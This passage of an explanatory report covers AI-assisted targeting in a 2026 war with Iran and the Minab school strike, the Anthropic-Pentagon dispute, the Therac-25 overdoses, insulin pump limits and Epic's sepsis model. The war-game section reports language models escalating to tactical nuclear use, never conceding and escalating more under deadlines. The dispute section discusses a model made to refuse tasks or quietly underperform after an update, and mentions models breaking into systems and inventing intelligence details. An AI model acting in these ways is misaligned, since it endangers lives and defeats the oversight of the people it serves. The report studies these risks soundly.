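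Critics fear that approval will become a formality at that speed. According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a careful check of one target takes an officer 30 minutes, checking 340 would take 170 hours, the work of about 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. Three separate checks of every target would need about 64 officers. A force with 50,000 people in the region could spare that many, at least for buildings and other fixed targets. More staff would not help much with a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes.

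### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) puts the death toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths.

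The school had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base beside it, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The preliminary US investigation found that officers at Central Command had worked out the target coordinates from outdated information, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had supplied the information, still labelled the school a military target. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the mistake.

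According to a letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026), an analyst questioned the site's military label as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating the site as a target. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, attributes this to a note that never reached the targeting system because the computer systems did not exchange data.

The public evidence does not show that AI chose the school. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. Klare calls AI's role "unclear", but writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, someone had added the school to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. The New York Times did not mention such a list in its account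 of the preliminary findings. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

The Minab strike is weak evidence that Maven was moving faster than people could check its work. Defense One drew that conclusion from the strike, and the worry about Maven is reasonable. But the school had been on the list for years, and the United States knew roughly when the war would start, so reviewers had plenty of time. They lacked the 2019 note and a reason to look again. Lawfare similarly blamed the Pentagon's procedures, whether or not AI was involved.

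Better use of AI might even have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that software could have detected the changes in satellite images, and that an internet search would have found the school, which had its own website. But a model on a classified network is isolated to protect military secrets, so it cannot check military data against public information unless someone provides a controlled way to bring that information in. A model that relied on the agency's database would have repeated the database's error and probably made it sound more certain.

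Investigators gave their official findings to Central Command in April, and an official told KEYT that examining failures that went back years had delayed their release since then. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission found the attack indiscriminate and caused by a reckless failure to verify the target, though he thinks the mission could have argued its case more fully.

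### How language models behave in war games

Planners could also ask a model what to do next in a crisis, which takes more judgement than ranking radar stations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and chose an action. The announcement did not have to be true. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen, to imitate the accidents of a real war.

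At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever made a concession or surrendered. Deadlines also changed their behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all, but when it knew a game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time.

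These numbers don't measure the chance that a model would start a nuclear war. Three models played 21 games under one set of rules, with no human players for comparison and no lives at stake. The models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. They also had full authority to act, whereas according to Cooper, people made the final decisions in the Iran war.

The effect of deadlines is a more useful finding, because it doesn't depend on the exact rate of escalation. A model that looks cautious in a test without time pressure may give very different advice when a planner mentions an ultimatum, so testers need to vary the time limit. The models' refusal to concede could also matter, because a busy commander may not think of a concession if an adviser never suggests one. The West Point experiment is closer to a planner's actual position, but its cadets could check the AI's advice against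 a picture, which isn't possible for a prediction about an enemy leader.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

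Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the government rejected any restrictions on national security grounds. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 6 March, a week after the war with Iran began, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days. The long deadline suggests that switching Claude off at once would not have been safe for a military using it in combat.

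Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| Law | Court | What the court decided | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in northern California | Blocked the designation temporarily in March, and ruled against the government in August | Observers expected the government to appeal |
| A 2018 law on the security of federal purchases, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to pause the designation in April, and upheld it by 2–1 on 25 September | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

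The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the record for the government's justification "slim." The Washington court was reviewing a different decision under a different law, and its majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a national security risk of the kind the law covers.

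The Washington ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's win in California. The full court had apparently not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

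### Safeguard or security risk

Anthropic and the Pentagon both want containment in this dispute, but Anthropic wanted to restrict the military's use of Claude, while the Pentagon wanted to limit how Anthropic could affect the military through the model.

The Pentagon argues that once planners depend on a model, a developer that objects to a mission could supply an update that makes the model refuse tasks or quietly perform worse, and commanders might find out only in the middle of an operation. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Another argument appeals to democracy, since voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a type of mission, but neither has much say in a company's terms of service. In April, when the appeals court refused to pause the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial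 harm" to one company against judges managing military technology in wartime, MeriTalk reported.

Anthropic argues that the company that trained a model is well placed to judge whether it is reliable enough to control a weapon, and that "any lawful use" could include uses for which it is too unreliable. Anthropic also stated its limits openly, which a saboteur would not do. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the Yale Journal on Regulation also pointed out.

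In March, Anthropic told the California court that it had no remote switch for Claude on military systems, and that the government and its cloud supplier had to approve any update. If this is true, the strength of each argument depends on how the developer exerts its influence.

If planners break a contract term, Claude keeps running, even in the middle of a mission, and Anthropic can only complain, sue or stop supplying new versions. The term therefore poses little security risk, but it is a weak safeguard because Anthropic may never learn of the breach. A refusal trained into the weights is a stronger safeguard because it works even without outside monitoring, but it is also a larger risk because the model could mistakenly refuse a lawful and urgent request. The Pentagon's worry is most convincing for updates, which could change almost anything about the model's behaviour.

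The Pentagon could reduce that risk by testing every update before installing it and keeping the previous version ready. Tests might still miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, and nobody can yet prove that a large model has none. A second supplier would help more, as long as the two models did not share a weakness. The Pentagon has since recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over Anthropic's role, according to Klare.

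Congress could settle part of the argument by setting limits itself. The Senate committee's draft of the next defence bill would ban the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also ban AI from applying lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This limit is looser than Anthropic's, because Directive 3000.09 uses the same phrase and permits autonomous weapons. But a law would apply to every supplier's model, and it would address the objection that a private company should not make the rules.

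### Monitoring a model that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic could search for past break-ins by its models because it held the records of their runs. On a classified network, the government holds the records, and a developer's engineers can examine them only with the right clearances and permission. The government could search them itself, but the Pentagon's Responsible AI division was understaffed when GAO reviewed it.

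Secrecy also makes incidents harder to report. If an engineer with a clearance learned that a model had invented a detail in an intelligence summary, they could not lawfully describe the classified parts to a state regulator or to researchers elsewhere. Other users of the same model might then repeat the mistake. The Minab strike, whatever AI's role was, shows how long public disclosure can take. The Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final public account more than 120 days after the strike, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

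Fixes arrive late for a similar reason. A developer can correct a fault for its commercial customers within hours, but a classified network's operators must first move the new version across the network boundary and test it. If that took six weeks, the faulty version would stay in use for longer than the 38 days in which US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran. Skipping the tests would be faster, but it would open the channel that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might misuse.

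### What the fiscal 2026 defence act requires

Congress had begun to address some of this before the dispute. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, which *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes in detail.

Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing advanced systems, including any that approach human-level general intelligence, and propose safeguards that keep people making the appropriate decisions. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. At the end of June 2026, no public information showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the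 April deadline.

Section 1533 more directly addresses the problem of checking a model that outsiders cannot see. It requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to develop a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses, covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles. Congress let the Pentagon decide what counts as passing. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Developers release new models several times a year, so some of the assessed models may be obsolete by then.

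The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days whenever it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and give reasons for the waiver. These notices should show Congress how often the Pentagon uses the exception for urgent military needs.

The assessment rule has a larger gap, because it applies only to "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and excludes systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A model that helped 400 planners choose targets could therefore avoid the compulsory assessment, even though an email-writing tool used by 5,000 clerks would need one.

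## Therac-25, insulin pumps and physical limits on treatment machines

Unlike Claude, which could influence the war with Iran only through people who read its answers, software in a treatment machine acts directly on a patient's body, and the harm may be irreversible before anyone can check the dose. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Its software was not AI, and doctors prescribed its doses. Automated insulin pumps also deliver a dangerous treatment under software control, and they set many of the doses themselves, using an algorithm much simpler than a modern AI model. Trials have found that these pumps improve their users' health.

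### One machine with two beams

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company, installed 11 Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government records to reconstruct what went wrong.

The Therac-25 fired a beam of electrons. In electron mode, for tumours near the surface, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, for deeper tumours, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target and produced X-rays, which passed through a filter that absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp for aligning the patient, in which the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the machine might fire the strong beam without the target and filter in place.

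The earlier Therac-20 prevented this with circuits and mechanical interlocks that did not depend on the computer. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. It also reused software from its older machines.

The Therac-20 shared a software fault with the Therac-25, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 kept blowing whenever new students used it. After the Therac-25 accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription were triggering the fault.

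### The two software faults

That fault depended on timing, and it caused two overdoses in Tyler, Texas:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and moved to the bottom of the screen. The software began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, went back, changed the "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds.
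3. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. The part that controlled the beam missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
4. The screen showed an electron treatment and the words "beam ready", so she turned on the beam.

Only someone who typed quickly could trigger the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise before he could reproduce it reliably, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to work faster. AECL had cited 2,700 hours of testing, but its quality manager later explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

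A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. During setup, the software ran one routine hundreds of times and added one to a counter each time. It checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. But the counter could hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes, with the turntable still in the alignment position, and the beam came on at full energy.

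### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The patient lost a breast and the use of her arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | She died of her cancer, but would otherwise have needed a hip replacement |
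| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, probably lower than in 1987 | She survived with scarring and a minor disability |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | He died of complications five months later |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | He died three weeks later |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | He died of complications in April, although he already had terminal cancer |

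The Therac-25 had an automatic shutdown, but it needed three high readings in a row and took 0.3 seconds to cut the beam. If the machine delivered 25,000 rads evenly over that time, the dose passed the 180 rads prescribed for the first Tyler patient in about two thousandths of a second. Neither the shutdown nor any operator could have cut the beam that quickly.

### Why people kept using the machine

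The operators had little reason to suspect an overdose. The strong beam overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the display showed a low dose or none. In Tyler, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Such messages were common and usually harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After many kinds of malfunction, the operator could resume treatment by pressing the "P" key. In Hamilton, the operator pressed it four times because the display showed no dose.

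In Tyler, the operator pressed "P" as the first patient was trying to get up from the table. She could not see or hear him from the control room because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. An operator involved in one of the overdoses later testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL had weaker grounds for its confidence. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and, without justification, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch system and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Yakima's staff relied on that claim when they ruled out the machine as the cause of their first patient's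 burns. AECL told them it knew of no similar injuries, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton. Each hospital therefore had to judge its own accident without knowing about the others, much like the Patriot crews who had not been warned about false missile tracks.

### What an independent interlock would have done

Suppose the beam's power supply runs through a switch that closes only if the target and filter are physically in place or the current is low enough for electron treatment. In Tyler, the current was high and the filter was absent, so the beam would have stayed off. The same switch would have stopped the 1987 Yakima overdose, although the software fault was different. Investigators never established what caused the first three overdoses. The switch would have prevented those too if they involved the same mismatch between beam and equipment, because it works regardless of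 why the software made the mistake.

The interlock has to check the right conditions. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position. An interlock using that sensor could have prevented the 1987 overdose, but probably not the two in Tyler, where the turntable was in the correct position for electrons and the beam settings were wrong. No interlock of this kind would catch a doctor's mistaken prescription, and hardware can break too. But if the interlock and the software fail independently, both have to fail before the patient is hurt.

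In June 1986, after the Tyler accidents, AECL proposed a circuit, independent of the software, that would cut the beam after a single high pulse. It announced the turntable sensor only in February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose. An AECL manager acknowledged that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented that overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them.

### How automated insulin delivery works

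People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness or die, while too little lets blood sugar rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. It is always safe for a radiation machine to deliver no radiation, but an insulin pump that delivers no insulin for long endangers the patient.

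Automated delivery works in a loop. A sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar and sends the reading by radio to an algorithm, which predicts where the level is heading and adjusts the pump. In the Omnipod 5 system, the algorithm recalculates the dose every five minutes, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.)

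diaTribe's *Tandem’s Control-IQ Cleared in United States* describes the rules of a competing algorithm, made by Tandem Diabetes Care. Control-IQ predicts blood sugar 30 minutes ahead, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Above 160, it raises the *basal* rate, the steady background flow of insulin. Below 112.5 it lowers the basal rate, and below 70 it stops it. If the prediction is above 180, Control-IQ can also give an extra correction dose, but at most once an hour and only about 60% of the full amount. People set these limits in advance, a looser form of Lampson's masking.

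If the Omnipod 5 receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it gives no more than the basal rate that the user or doctor has programmed. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers of all controllers of this type to show that safe therapy continues when devices lose contact and when they reconnect. The controller must also record its commands, alarms and malfunctions. The Therac-25 kept no such record, which made its accidents much harder to investigate.

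### What the trials found

In a randomized trial of 101 children aged 6 to 13, one group used Control-IQ and the other used a sensor with an ordinary pump. Over four months, the Control-IQ group spent 67% of the time in the target range and the other group 55%, according to Innolitics, which summarises FDA records. The difference is almost three hours a day.

Larger trials have tested the iLet bionic pancreas, which needs only the user's weight to start and then makes all the dosing decisions, although users still tell it when they eat. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* reviewed four 13-week studies, the largest with 324 participants. In most, the comparison group kept its usual insulin treatment, often with a glucose sensor. The device lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over roughly three months, by about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, with little increase in dangerously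 low blood sugar.

The review describes all four studies as randomized trials, but the smallest appears to be an extension in which 90 people from an earlier comparison group switched to the device. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association* reports that one child in that extension developed ketoacidosis because the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed, a problem that even a good algorithm cannot fix.

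These trials are good evidence of an average benefit but weak evidence about rare faults. Nobody in the Control-IQ trial had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, but even if all 101 children had used the algorithm, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% over four months.

### A faulty sensor and a dose cap

Suppose a person's blood sugar is 110 mg/dL, exactly on target, but a faulty sensor reads 260. One unit of insulin lowers this person's blood sugar by 50 mg/dL over the next few hours. The algorithm calculates the dose as

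**(260 − 110) / 50 = 3 units**

The correct dose is zero. The table shows where blood sugar would end up under different caps, ignoring food and the body's own defences against low blood sugar.

| Most insulin the pump may give | Sensor wrong, true level 110 | Sensor right, true level 260 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | Below zero on paper, so probably fatal without help | 110 |
| 2 units | 10, life-threatening | 160 |
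| 1 unit | 60, too low but usually treatable with sugary food | 210 |
| Half a unit | 85, safe | 235 |

A cap of one unit greatly reduces the harm but does not remove it. The cap also has to cover several hours. If it applied only to each dose, and the pump could give one dose an hour, a sensor stuck at 260 would make the pump deliver all three units in three hours. A rule that allowed 60% of the calculated dose would be weaker still in this case, because it would permit 1.8 units at once.

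The right-hand column shows the drawback of a tight cap. If the reading is correct, the person needs three units, and the cap leaves their blood sugar high until they give themselves more. The Therac-25 interlock had no such drawback, since no patient ever needs the strong beam without its filter. But a dose of insulin that is too much for one person may be right for another, or for the same person after a meal.

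An alarm for low blood sugar would not help here if it relied on the same sensor, because the reading would still be high. This is a common-cause failure, and it can happen even when the sensor isn't broken, because the drug hydroxyurea can make sensors read too high. The FDA summary warns people taking the drug not to use the Omnipod 5 algorithm, because it could deliver too much insulin. A second sensor of the same type might make the same error, so a finger-prick test that uses a different method would be a more independent check.

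### When stopping causes the harm

Switching off the beam on a radiation machine is usually safe because staff can finish the treatment later. When a ventilator is switched off, a patient who cannot breathe unaided needs another ventilator or someone squeezing a bag by hand within minutes. A patient whose insulin pump is switched off has more time but also needs another source of insulin. A stop control on a ventilator or insulin pump therefore has to put the patient in a safe state, not just stop the machine.

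In November 2026, Tandem recalled certain Mobi insulin pumps because they could wrongly detect a blockage and suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Calculating an injury rate would require knowing how many people used the pumps.

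Suspending delivery does little harm if the tube is blocked, because little insulin is reaching the user anyway. But if the alarm is false, the suspension cuts off insulin the user was receiving. A user who is awake can restart the pump within a minute, but one who sleeps through the alarm may go without insulin for hours.

An earlier fault in the Mobi involved the small motor that makes the pump vibrate during alerts, which plays no part in delivering insulin. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025), some software versions could falsely detect that this motor had failed, then stop all insulin and cut the connection to the glucose sensor. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025. A pump that cannot alert its user is dangerous, but continuing at the basal rate while sounding an alarm might have been safer than stopping.

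A third fault left users with a better fallback. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes software that could misjudge the trend in blood sugar at the start or end of a gap in sensor data, and so deliver too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to turn off the automation and let the pump follow their programmed settings, so they still received insulin without the automatic adjustments. The fault also shows why the US rules cover reconnection, since returning from a fallback to automatic control can itself be dangerous.

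Even the basal rate can be unsafe, because it can further lower blood sugar that is already low. Tandem's older Basal-IQ feature therefore suspends insulin when it predicts low blood sugar. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* explains that delivery resumes after 120 minutes of suspension within any 150-minute period, which protects a user whose sensor wrongly keeps reading low.

### The cost of tight limits

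Restricting the use of a machine can block treatment, just as a dose cap can. In February 1987, the FDA had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and the restriction lasted until August. The FDA made an exception for patients whose need outweighed the risk. The beam was safe when off, but six months without it could have delayed cancer treatment for patients who had no other machine nearby.

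Limits on who may use a device can do similar harm. The Omnipod 5 summary advises against using the algorithm in people on dialysis because nobody had evaluated its safety for them. This precaution is sensible, but these patients may have a lot to gain. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* tested a different system in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. They used the automated system and their usual treatment for 20 days each, in random order. They spent 52.8% of the time in the target glucose range with automation and 37.7% without it. One person had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the automated period, though not while the automation was running. The trial was too small and short to establish that the system is safe, but it suggests that excluding these patients could deprive them of a useful treatment.

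New evidence can justify wider limits. The Omnipod 5 summary also advised against use in pregnancy, but Tandem's newer Control-IQ+ is now approved for use in pregnancy with type 1 diabetes. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* lists a trial with 91 pregnant women among the supporting evidence. Tandem also ran a 13-week study of adults who planned to use a basal rate above 3 units an hour, according to Innolitics. A cap set for people who need much less insulin could leave these adults undertreated every day, even when the sensor, algorithm and pump work correctly.

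## A sepsis model outside its test conditions, and US rules on medical AI

A medical AI can end up outside the conditions it was designed for even if it stays in the same hospital, because patients, equipment and treatments change. The software keeps running normally, so staff may not notice. A well-studied example is a program that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses.

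Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic had developed and tested it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

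### The Michigan test

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured how well it ranked patients by risk using the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

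They also counted alerts at a threshold within the range that Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those alerts (12%) were correct, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 460 cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by much.

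Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients the model caught. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one the alert might have helped.

### Why the results differed

Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The first version of the model also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. When a doctor who suspected sepsis ordered antibiotics, the score rose, so the model appeared to predict what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan researchers therefore excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

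The model's performance also depends on the hospital. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83% across published tests.

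Even if the model ranks patients equally well everywhere, a change in who comes to the hospital can make its alerts less useful. At Michigan, 6.6% of stays involved sepsis, and the model flagged 33% of those stays and 17% of the rest. Suppose the hospital opens a large short-stay unit and the sepsis rate falls to 2%. At the same flagging rates, the unchanged model would flag 66 of the 200 stays with sepsis in every 10,000, and about 1,670 of the other 9,800. The share of correct alerts would fall from 12% to under 4%.

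### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms start to respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them, which is called *alert fatigue*. At Michigan, the model would have flagged about 22 new patients a day at this threshold, fewer than three of them correctly. If each check took 15 minutes, staff would have spent five and a half hours a day on them. If staff had learned that seven alerts in eight were false and skipped half of all alerts at random, the model would have helped them find 17% of sepsis cases instead of 33%.

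Alert fatigue is almost the opposite of automation bias, but both can occur in the same hospital. A nurse who ignores most alerts may also be reassured when a patient has none. At Michigan, about 5% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis, so the absence of an alert was weak evidence that a patient was safe.

An interlock can keep a radiation beam off, but it would be of little use with the sepsis model, which does harm mainly when staff fail to treat a patient, because no mechanism can block a failure to act.

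### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to flag many possible cases. It said a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, and that each hospital needs to find its own balance. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

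The point about thresholds is correct, but it addresses only half of the criticism. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of missed cases above 67%. Raising the threshold would not have changed the area under the curve, which measures performance across all thresholds. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, because early treatment could have saved some of their lives. Whether that justifies 6,971 alerts depends on what else the staff would have done with the time spent responding to them.

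### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

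| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold score | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 90% | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 92% | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its alerts typically came two to ten hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis, which often leaves time to order tests or start treatment. But most alerts were still false, and staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

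The threshold column shows why a hospital cannot just copy another's settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there.

The last column covers patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage, so the researchers excluded these patients. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of the total. A slower laboratory could put more cases in the excluded group, even if the hospital's patients and software stayed the same.

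The model's alerts can also affect how accurate it appears. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the study's definition of sepsis required both, so some alerts may have led to the orders that made them count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The hospitals could no longer easily switch the model off, although the study did not measure whether it saved lives.

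As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of Epic's sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model averaged 65%. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. This is a fair defence of the second version but doesn't help patients at hospitals that still use the first.

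### Intended use as a legal boundary

Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its *intended use*, meaning the purpose, patients and conditions for which a company offers it. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a device, unless an exemption applies. A company must usually seek FDA review again before it changes a device's intended use or makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

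This boundary limits changes by the manufacturer much more than it protects against changes at the hospital. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, the software stays the same, so the manufacturer has no new version to submit. Manufacturers must report harmful events to the FDA, but a missed case of sepsis may look like an ordinary late diagnosis that nobody connects with the software.

Retraining a model on recent patients is an obvious remedy when conditions change, but under the rule on modifications it can count as a significant change that needs a new submission. A company might then leave an outdated model in use to avoid the delay and expense.

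### Planning changes in advance

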